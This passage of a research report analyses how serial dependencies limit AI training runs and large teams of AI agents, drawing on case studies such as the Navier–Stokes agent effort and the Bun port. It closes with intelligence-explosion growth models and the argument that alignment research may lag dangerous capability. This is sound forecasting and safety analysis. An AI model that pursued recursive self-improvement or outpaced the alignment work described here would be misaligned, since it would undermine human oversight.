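| 40 | 125,000 | 5 |
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 101 |

Increasing the batch size from 1 million to 10 million tokens saves 900,000 updates and uses less than twice as much data. Increasing it from 100 million to 1 billion saves only 9,000 updates and uses nine times as much data.

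The derivation of N_min assumes that each step follows the gradient and that the loss curves in a simple way near the current parameters, so N_min is not a lower limit for every training method. If the loss were exactly quadratic, a method that used its full curvature as well as the gradient could reach the minimum in one step.

### Tests of the critical batch size

McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on many unfounded assumptions, but they found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on tasks ranging from image recognition to the video game Dota 2. The noise scale also rose during training, so later updates can use larger batches.

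Recent tests on language models support the idea of a critical batch size, but not the use of the noise scale to estimate it. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly for two models, with one billion and seven billion parameters. They copied each model at various points in its training and trained the copies for two billion more tokens with different batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. Over training, it started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also treats the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate.

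Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model in three ways:

| Batch (documents) | Updates | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 157,000 | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 89,000 | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 39,000 | 2.5506 |

Merrill and colleagues recommend increasing the batch size gradually, which saved 43% of the updates and gave the lowest loss. Using the largest batch throughout saved 75%, and the final loss was only 0.002 higher than with the smallest batch, well within the 0.01 they treated as noise. The largest batch's disadvantage was clearer on question-answering tasks, where the smallest batch did best. The numbers of updates were calculated for this report from the amounts of text.

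*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (March 2026) reported a similar result for much shorter training runs. Each run used 10.4 billion tokens, with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best loss varied by at most 0.004 across batch sizes, although the largest batch needed only about an eighth as many updates as the smallest.

The critical batch size appears to depend mainly on the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law that other researchers had fitted in 2024:

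critical batch ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the total number of training tokens. For 10.4 billion tokens the law gives 1.2 million, which roughly agrees with the result from March 2026. For a trillion tokens it gives 10 million, the figure in the worked example, though this is an extrapolation, since the paper applied the law only up to 152 billion tokens. The number of updates at the critical batch is D divided by the batch size, so it grows as D^0.53. A hundred times as much data therefore needs about 11 times as many updates (this text's own arithmetic).

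*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the number of updates needed to reach a given loss at each batch size depends on the data budget and hardly at all on model size. A larger model therefore adds work to each update without adding many updates to the chain. In the 2018 formula, the smallest batch always needs the least data, but the newer paper's law allows a larger batch to be best. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also distinguishes the critical batch size from the one that gives the best final model.

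### From updates to days

The minimum duration of a training run is

number of updates × minimum time per update

More processors shorten an update by sharing the batch and the arithmetic within each layer. But the update still has to go through the layers in order, then back through them to calculate the gradient. The processors also have to combine their gradients before the next update starts, and communication between them takes time. Eventually, adding processors no longer makes an update faster.

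No established figure exists for the minimum time per update, so suppose it is two seconds. In the worked example, the 200,000 updates at the critical batch size would then take at least 4.6 days. Even an unlimited batch would reduce this only to 2.3 days, because 100,000 updates would remain. If the minimum were 20 seconds, the same two runs would take at least 46 and 23 days (this report's calculations).

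Actual training runs are much longer. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put current runs at three months or more. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, the training time of frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

By the span law, a training run takes at least as long as its span, so its duration is only an upper limit on the span. If a run of 200,000 updates takes 90 days, each update takes 39 seconds on average. With enough processors to cut this to two seconds, the same chain of updates would take less than five days. A run may last for months only because its developers do not have 20 times as many processors.

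Economics also limits how long a run should take. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that runs longer than 14 or 15 months would do worse than runs that started later, with better hardware and algorithms. In July 2025 Epoch AI put the limit at about nine months and expected frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029.

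Such limits follow from a simple version of the argument. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and uses the hardware and methods available when it starts. If these improve at a continuous rate g per year, the output of a run of L years is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. A limit of nine months corresponds to hardware and methods that together become 3.8 times as productive each year. With a tenfold yearly improvement, the best length would be about five months (this text's own arithmetic). The limit depends on the rate of progress, not on the chain of updates, so it can be far longer than the minimum duration.

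Chan and colleagues point out that developers can avoid some long training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model or by training more efficiently, so the length of a run doesn't by itself determine how much training slows AI progress.

Such improvements can themselves require long chains of serial steps. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and the next update depends on how good they are, so the chain of updates includes the chains of tokens in those answers. Lian and colleagues trained ThreadWeaver this way for 350 updates, each based on 1,024 answers. If the longest path in each batch had 40,000 tokens and each token took 14 milliseconds, the writing alone would take at least 2.3 days, however many processors shared the answers (this report's calculation). Developers can shorten this by starting the next answers before the update is finished, but the model then learns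 from answers that a slightly older version wrote.

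## What teams of AI agents have achieved in parallel

Companies that announce what a team of AI agents has done rarely say how long one agent would have needed. Without that second time, nobody can separate the effect of having many agents from the effect of having fast ones. Nie and colleagues measured both times for one part of their work on finite groups, Glauberman's Z* theorem. Agents running the model GPT-5.6 Sol constructed the Lean proof twice, once working one at a time and once with up to ten working together:

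| | One at a time | Up to ten at once | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (hours) | 51.4 | 12.3 | −76.1% |
| Total tokens (billions) | 2.09 | 3.04 | +45.7% |
| Output tokens (millions) | 7.65 | 9.08 | +18.7% |

The team was 4.2 times as fast. Output tokens are the text the agents wrote, and the total also includes the text they read.

Another test in the same project suggests why the team needed more tokens. One agent proved 21 theorems from a section of a book in a single continuing session, which took 17.3 hours. With a fresh session for each theorem, the same theorems took 23.6 hours, and the agents had to work out the section's notation and assumptions 21 times. A continuing session therefore saves work, but only if the agent proves the theorems one after another, because agents that start at the same time can't learn from each other's sessions.

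### Waiting for another agent's result

In the full project, the agents usually formalize one section of a book at a time, with a separate agent for each result. Nobody knows all the dependencies in advance, so the system records which results are in progress to prevent two agents from formalizing the same one. When an agent discovers that it needs another result, it waits if another agent is already working on that result. Otherwise, the system starts work on it at once.

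Sometimes two finished pieces don't fit together, for example because two books define the same object differently. An agent then has to reconcile them, and may change definitions that other agents are using. All other agents stop until it has finished, so only one reconciliation can happen at a time.

Each hour of reconciliation therefore adds an hour to the project, however many agents there are. By Amdahl's law, if reconciliation takes 20 hours of a 1,000-hour job, no team can be more than 50 times as fast as one agent. Nie and colleagues did not measure how much time their agents lost this way.

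### The span of the Z* proof

If the ten agents did the same 51.4 hours of work as the single agent, the formula for timed runs gives a span of between 8.0 hours, which is (12.3 − 5.14)/0.9, and 12.3 hours. An unlimited number of agents would then have been at most about 6.5 times as fast as one.

The token counts suggest that the team did more work than the single agent, which lowers the estimate:

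| Assumption about the team's work | Work (hours) | Span at least (hours) | Greatest speedup over one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for one agent | 51.4 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Grew with output tokens | 61.0 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Grew with total tokens | 74.9 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The last three columns are this text's own arithmetic, apart from the 51.4 hours.

These lower limits assume a greedy schedule. The team's schedule may not have been greedy, because an agent waiting for another's result may still have counted towards the limit of ten agents. The estimates are also too high if the ten agents slowed one another down by compiling Lean files on the same processors.

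Even if the estimate is right, it need not reflect a long chain of theorems. The longest run by a single agent lasted 7.6 hours. If the agent spent that whole run on one proof, and every other proof was independent of it, a greedy team of ten could have taken up to 7.6 + (51.4 − 7.6)/10 = 12.0 hours, almost exactly the recorded time (own calculation). This would happen if the team started the longest proof last. In that case, starting it first or splitting it into lemmas for several agents would have saved hours.

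Both runs also began with correct Lean versions of every definition and theorem statement. The agents did not have to find sources or translate anything, and they probably had few conflicts to reconcile. The estimate therefore covers only the writing of proofs. In a complete formalization, the agents would first have to get the statements right, which took several rounds of review elsewhere in the project. Nie and colleagues report only one timing for each schedule, so part of the difference could be luck in finding proofs.

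### Divisible and sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison of agent teams, measured how often they succeed, not how long they take. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and instructions. For each model, it compared a single agent with four kinds of small team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and their answers were simply joined together. In the other three, the agents reported to a coordinator, talked to each other, or did both.

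| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Relative change across the four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

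Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3%.

For the financial questions, one agent could study company filings while others looked at news and operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft usually took a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, put the materials in place and made it. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory. The lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

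The experiment was harder on teams than real use would be, because the agents in a team had to share a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 20 rounds and a task includes eight rounds that must be done in order. One agent can finish them, but four agents with five rounds each can't unless one takes over another's unfinished work. A company that added three agents would normally give each its own full budget and leave the first agent's unchanged. The losses in Minecraft therefore show that dividing a fixed budget harms sequential work, but they don't show that adding agents with their own budgets would.

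Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and Minecraft to sequential dependencies, which is plausible given the examples. They did not measure the span of any task, but they gave each set of tasks a complexity score based partly on how much its steps depend on one another. The scores were almost equal (0.41 for finance and 0.42 for Minecraft). Their 20-parameter formula for predicting success explained 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. A much simpler formula, based on the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%.

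All these teams were small, with at most four agents in the prediction formula. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination used more tokens than were saved. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall, and the per-agent figure does not show that eight is the fastest team size.

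### Critical steps in the Kimi agent swarm

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a form of span to train its Kimi K2.5 model to manage other agents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), divides a job into stages. In each stage the main agent either uses a tool or launches a group of subagents, which work in parallel. The number of critical steps is then

sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

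Suppose the main agent takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then one more step to combine their results. The total is 54 steps, of which 32 are critical. A fourth subagent doing 20 steps of unnecessary work would raise the total to 74 without changing the critical steps. Splitting the original 52 subagent steps into 17, 17 and 18 would reduce the critical steps to 20.

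Critical steps can overstate the span, because each stage ends only when its slowest subagent finishes. For example, if one chain has a task of 10 steps followed by one of 30, and an independent chain has a task of 30 steps followed by one of 10, two agents working straight through would need 40 steps. If both agents have to finish their first task before either starts the second, they need 60, plus the main agent's steps. The measure also counts every step as equally long.

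Moonshot trained only the main agent and kept the subagents fixed, because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a correct answer. Limiting critical steps instead of total steps gave the main agent a reason to delegate. Moonshot also rewarded it for launching subagents, because it otherwise tended to do everything itself, which the report calls "serial collapse". Another reward, for the share of subtasks the subagents completed, discouraged it from launching many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the quality of the result counted.

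According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* model card, a swarm of agents scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and a single agent scored 60.6%. A single agent that managed its limited memory better scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement did not require a swarm. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many separate facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and a single agent 72.7%. The swarm can have up to 100 subagents, but Moonshot reports that it cuts elapsed time by at most a factor of 4.5.

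Outsiders can't easily check how much the training contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, says Moonshot has not published enough detail to reproduce it. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) also measures other research agents in critical steps, and warns that redundant subagents can inflate the ratio of total to critical steps, just as extra branches can when a single model splits its reasoning. If the answers are equally good, a low count of critical steps is better evidence of speed than a high ratio.

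### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

About 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, the largest team so far for which figures are available. OpenAI reports that formalizing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

The agents' work came to less than 880,000 agent-hours, because many of them joined late. OpenAI had also set agents to work on the other open Millennium problems and on some easier questions, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered that question in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. If the Euler work began at the same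 time as everything else, the reassigned agents had about 38 hours left (this report's calculation).

The groups tried different approaches. Agents could send messages only within their group, but OpenAI later used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The effort therefore combined trial parallelism with a chain of results that included the Euler solution and the collected ideas. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about one every 20 minutes for each agent if all 10,000 were present throughout.

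The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. Spread over 880,000 agent-hours, that is 41 tokens per second for each agent. The much smaller models that wrote a token every 14 milliseconds produced about 71 per second. Unless OpenAI's model is much faster than those, its agents must have been writing much of the time. There is therefore no sign of the widespread idleness that would imply a long span, and the lower limit on the span could be close to zero.

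The upper limit is firmer. This route to the proof needed at most 88 hours from its starting point, but people disagree about what that point was. The proof relies on a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, an approach that Scientific American traces to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge took it up with the help of language models about a year before OpenAI's announcement, and on 15 August they used it to solve a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that it later connected with their work.

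OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of this work before its release. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, so some would have worked on the versions with a force even without a hint.

If the agents benefited from the earlier work, part of the chain was complete before they started. Three weeks passed between 15 August and the proof on 5 September, and Buckmaster and Alpöge's collaboration goes back a year. The published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are older still, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The dispute therefore affects which steps the 88 hours include, but not the figure itself.

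### A compiler and a large code port

Software projects show more clearly what slows down a team of agents, because they leave a record of every change. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C into machine code. It took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

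The agents had no coordinator. Each one chose a task and claimed it by putting a file in a shared folder. This worked while the compiler was failing many separate tests, since each agent could fix a different failure. It stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. The bugs formed a chain, because the agents could discover each one only after fixing the one before.

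Carlini broke this chain using GCC, an established C compiler. In each test, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files and the new compiler handled a random selection of the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the agent could narrow it down further. Different agents now found different bugs. If there were 160 independent bugs that each took an hour to fix, this would reduce the time from 160 hours to ten. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

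The method needs a working compiler to compare with, and researchers who don't know the answer to their question have no such reference. Even with this method, new features kept breaking old ones near the end, and Carlini had to add automatic tests that blocked such changes. The agents also could not produce a small enough version of the code that starts Linux on some computers, so they used GCC for that part.

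The port of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, was larger. Claude agents translated 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*), at a cost of about $165,000 at public prices (Willison, 2026). Sumner first spent three hours with Claude developing rules for translating common patterns, and had agents work out how long each piece of data must stay in memory. They tried the rules on three files before starting on all 1,448. As with interfaces in engineering, settling the rules first allowed agents to translate files without waiting for one another.

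Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to undo each other's work, because they shared one copy of the project and used commands that affected all of it. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so the limit was storage, which does not appear in a dependency graph. Sumner banned those commands, along with slow ones such as compiling, and eventually divided 64 agents among four copies.

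Translating the files took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and at that point none of the code compiled. Fixing the compiler errors took about another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on making the commands work and getting the whole program to pass its tests. Sumner's hourly record shows that the agents made 65% of their 6,502 recorded changes in the first three days, including about 3,800 on the third day alone. They averaged about 280 a day over the other eight days (counted for this report). Changes vary in size, and a difficult bug can keep an agent busy for hours, so the slowdown does not prove that agents were idle. But one would expect such a slowdown when thousands of independent tasks give way to a few that involve the whole program.

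### Running the same job with fewer agents

The span law implies that the compiler's span was at most two weeks and the port's at most 11 days. Neither project shows how much time the additional agents saved. Four agents might have finished the port in 12 days or in several months. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year for the port, but engineers differ from agents in speed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of workers.

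A second run with a smaller team could narrow this down considerably. Suppose that 1,000 agents had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and that both teams were greedy and did the same work. If the smaller team had taken 120 hours, the work would be at most 120,000 agent-hours, or 12 hours for each of the larger team's 10,000 agents. The span would then be at least 76 hours, so adding agents could have saved at most 12 of the 88 hours. If the smaller team had instead taken 800 hours, the work would be at least 712,000 agent-hours. The larger team would then have needed at least 71 hours to do it, and adding agents might have saved days (the arithmetic for both cases is this report's own).

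Comparing team sizes on a search that relies on trial parallelism would take several runs at each size, because a small team could find the right approach by luck before a large one does. Every run would need the same model and the same starting information, but OpenAI switched its agents to a better version of the model partway through. Such a comparison would cost millions of dollars for the Navier–Stokes problem, but it would be affordable for a project like the C compiler, at about $20,000 a run.

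## What the bounds imply for very large numbers of AI researchers

The number of AI researchers working on a problem could grow much faster than a human team could. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a field could have about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours, by taking computing power from other uses, or within weeks, by installing new hardware. Whether the research would then finish much sooner depends on its work and its span. The work law and the span law imply three ways to lower the minimum time: adding researchers, making them faster and shortening the longest chain of dependent steps.

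Take an invented research programme with 3,000 researcher-years of work and a span of 15 years. Its parallelism is 200.

| Team | Span (years) | At least (years) | At most, if greedy (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at human speed | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 300 at human speed, with a shorter chain | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3,000 at human speed | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| 300 at ten times human speed | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
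| 1,000,000 at human speed | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A team of 3,000 working at human speed and a team of 300 working ten times as fast can do the same amount of work in a year, but the faster team finishes in at most a sixth of the time. Even a million copies working at human speed would need 15 years.

More copies can keep research on pace if it gets harder only by requiring more work. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If the hypothetical programme needed 18 times as much work but its span stayed at 15 years, 18 times as many people would finish it in the same 15 to 25 years. If the extra difficulty lengthened the span instead, the programme would take longer even with the extra people.

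### Experiments that faster thinking cannot hurry

Suppose that five of the 15 years on the critical path are experiments that take a fixed time, such as following patients. Copies that think ten times as fast reduce the other ten years to one, so the path takes six years instead of the 1.5 it would take if all of it sped up tenfold, and even infinitely fast copies would need five years.

Even six years may be too low, because a different chain can become the longest. A chain with eight years of experiments and four years of thinking originally takes 12 years, which is too short to delay the programme. With faster thinking it takes 8.4 years and becomes the critical path.

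*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) does a similar calculation for chip design. If one stage took a fifth of the original time, speeding it up by a factor of 20 makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast. Speeding up a stage may save no time if it had slack, for example because its output was already waiting for a mandatory review.

### Why a power law can look like a span limit

Economists usually model research without a span. Write Q for the level of technology and P for the number of researchers. In the standard growth equation, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI research,

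increase in Q per year = δ × P^λ × Q^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the scale. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes diminishing returns to research done at the same time, because people duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

However small λ is, as long as it is above zero, enough researchers can make progress as fast as anyone likes. The span law instead limits the speedup on a fixed graph to W/S. Yet the two rules can agree closely over the range of team sizes for which data exist. Suppose that a team takes W/P + S years to complete the invented programme, the looser form of Brent's bound. An economist who had seen only teams of 100 to 400 people could fit a power law with λ = 0.5:

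| Researchers | W/P + S (years) | Power law, P^0.5 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 42.4 |
| 200 | 30 | 30 |
| 400 | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 13.4 |
| 10,000 | 15.3 | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.0 | 0.4 |

The power law and W/P + S differ by at most about 6% for teams of 100, 200 and 400 people, but for a million people the power law predicts five months and W/P + S predicts 15 years. The power law assumes that adding 1% more people makes a team 0.5% faster, whatever its size. Under W/P + S, the gain is 200/(P + 200)%, which falls from 0.67% for a team of 100 to 0.5% for 200, 0.33% for 400 and 0.0002% for a million, so the power law fits only near 200.

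The forecasts extrapolate very far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy. Assuming fivefold growth in research effort, which it calls a conservative estimate, it finds that technology advances about 50-fold in a decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. The growth must be fivefold every year to produce this result, so the number of effective researchers rises by a factor of nearly ten million over the decade (this report's arithmetic). The paper acknowledges that λ might fall as the number of researchers grows, because they could do the most parallelizable tasks first.

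A small fall in λ could affect whether AI progress keeps accelerating. Tadepalli asks whether it could do so with a fixed number of computer chips and human researchers, which requires two returns to be greater than one. The return for efficiency concerns how many AI researchers the chips can run, and Tadepalli estimates it at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability concerns how many research tasks AI can do at all, and is estimated at 3.45. Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations. Both returns are proportional to λ, so if λ fell by 7% as the number of researchers grew, the central estimate for efficiency would drop below one (this report's own calculation).

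Tadepalli separates the number of researchers from their ability because more copies may not replace better researchers. The simpler growth models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In the dependency graph, a task that no team member can do never finishes, however large the team is.

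There is a good argument for a constant λ when the model describes a whole economy, because extra researchers can start new research programmes. If a hundred independent programmes each have a parallelism of 200, together they can keep 20,000 people busy. But no single programme finishes sooner, just as with the hundred copies of the seven-task project. If AI researchers need the result of one programme before they can start the next, having other programmes to work on doesn't help them.

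### Trammell's limit on usable effort

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models should not let progress rise without limit as researchers are added. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

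Doubling the inputs to an ordinary factory at least doubles its output, because it can do everything twice. Doubling the inputs to research is not guaranteed to double its output, because a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing. A second team helps only if it does something different and someone can combine the results.

Trammell's paper, which the Epoch AI article summarizes, therefore adds an input called parallelization technology. It includes whatever helps people divide research, carry out the parts, coordinate them and put the results together. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or this technology. If M is the largest number of researchers who can usefully work at once, the rule can be written as

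usable researchers = min(P, M)

increase in Q per year = δ × min(P, M)^λ × Q^(1−β)

These equations are this text's own way of writing Trammell's rule.

The work law and the span law together give a rule of the same form, in which the speedup over one worker is at most min(P, W/S) and the parallelism, W/S, corresponds to M. By Brent's theorem, a greedy team achieves at least half of that maximum. The main difference is that M can grow. If a better simulator shortened the invented programme's span from 15 years to 10 without changing the work, its parallelism would rise from 200 to 300.

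This growth matters most if AI improves itself. Suppose AI researchers run on a fixed number of chips and Q measures the efficiency of their algorithms, so P grows in proportion to Q. In the standard model, the growth rate of Q is then proportional to Q^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, growth keeps accelerating and Q reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity, although the model would break down before then. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from empirical evidence that this kind of feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

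Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

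For example, let λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, and suppose that M is the scarcer input unless it grows at least as fast as Q:

| M grows in proportion to | Change in the growth rate when Q rises tenfold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q, or faster | +26% | standard explosion |
| Q^0.9 | +12% | slower explosion |
| Q^0.8 | none | exponential growth |
| Q^0.6 | −21% | growth slows down |

The number of usable researchers needed to keep the growth rate constant rises as Q^0.8, so growth accelerates only if M grows faster than that. Past growth rates alone cannot show whether it will, because if M was greater than P in the past, the data contain no information about M.

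Trammell thinks that parallelization technology usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than the difficulty of working in parallel did. If so, estimates of past returns to research can rule out an explosion but cannot establish that one will follow. If algorithms improved more slowly than research inputs grew, self-improvement with fixed inputs does not explode in Trammell's model either.

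In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff, Trammell and colleagues do not assume constant returns to simultaneous research. They roughly calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if a one-point increase on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the current figure is about 9% and rising. They assume that algorithms improve as fast as research effort grows, since both have roughly tripled each year. The result therefore applies to recent levels of effort, not to a million researchers.

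### What might limit millions of AI researchers

Even with an unlimited number of chips, researchers could not quickly find the best model by trying every possible one at once. Trammell points out that a model with ten trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, even if each parameter is a single bit. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and their choices depend on earlier results.

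Trammell names two bottlenecks. The first is the serial depth of experiments. Training a model includes steps that must wait for earlier ones, as the limit on useful batch size shows. The second is coordination, because a million researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

Better organization can ease the second bottleneck. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), AI agents tried to make programs for graphics processors run faster. Agents that had specialized roles and shared their findings wrote programs that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents exploring independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared findings but had no specialized roles. These results show that organization affects how useful parallel agents are, but they don't show how the largest useful number of agents grows.

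AI researchers have some advantages over people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and records of experiments without years of training. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time rise in M. Each copy could also become more intelligent, and AI researchers would presumably not leave to found competing companies. But for now, copies of the same model think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

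Nobody has yet estimated M for AI research, so although a limit could matter, we don't know when it would. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring each group's progress over a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Giving every group the same starting point and the same amount of time would help to separate the effect of duplication from that of ideas getting harder to find.

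### The time around the feedback loop

In the standard growth equation, every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) replaces this with separate rounds, in each of which an AI system helps to build a better one. The time a round takes is called the generation time. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the generation times, progress reaches infinity at a finite date only if

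T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite

and the improvements add up to infinity.

If the generation time can never fall below some minimum above zero, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so total progress stays finite over that period, however large the improvements are. This may be true even if generation times fall towards zero. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the total time grows without limit, so any finite period still contains only finitely many rounds.

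In 1985, Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which infinitely many rounds take a finite total time. Each round doubles the speed of the computers that the researchers run on. If the first round takes two years, the next take one year, six months, three months and so on, for a total of four years.

If no round can take less than a month, the first five rounds take almost four years together, and every later round takes a month. Speed then doubles 12 times a year, increasing by a factor of 4,096 annually, but there is no singularity. Forethought likewise warns that AI research could move dangerously fast without a singularity. If this research ran ten times as fast as before, each year would bring a decade's progress.

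Adding researchers can reduce the generation time of a round to its span but no further. Beyond that, they have to work faster or find a shorter chain of dependent steps. Forethought notes that different loops have very different lengths. Redesigning the instructions and tools around a model can take seconds, improving its main training takes months, and developing a new way to print chips takes decades. If nothing else changes, the shortest loops will probably run out of improvements, so the longer ones will matter too.

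When λ is low, many researchers waste effort by working at the same time, but a larger team can make up for this. It can't make up for a long generation time, because the researchers still have to wait for a result. Forethought suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative about the span than the number of agents they run.

### Problems that may need serial time

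Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *a note about differential technological development* that this research probably needs a lot of serial work. Many people can observe in parallel how current systems behave, but Soares thinks that directing a very capable system safely requires the right concepts for thinking about minds. In the worst case, a new generation of researchers has to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone can finish it.

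Soares also argues that gifted newcomers to the field tend to start a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one, so a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time.

The argument is strongest when alignment has to be solved before someone builds a dangerous system. Suppose solving alignment takes 600 researcher-years of work and has a span of 15 years, while building the dangerous system takes 3,000 researcher-years and has a span of five years.

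| Researchers on each | Alignment solved (years) | Dangerous system built (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at human speed | 15–17 | 10–15 |
| 1,000,000 at human speed | 15 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 at ten times human speed | 1.5 | 0.5 |

More copies bring the dangerous system forward by at least five years but alignment by at most two. Faster thinking shortens the chain of dependent steps in both programmes, but the dangerous system still arrives first. Adding automated researchers to both could therefore make the problem worse, even if they were as good at alignment as at everything else.

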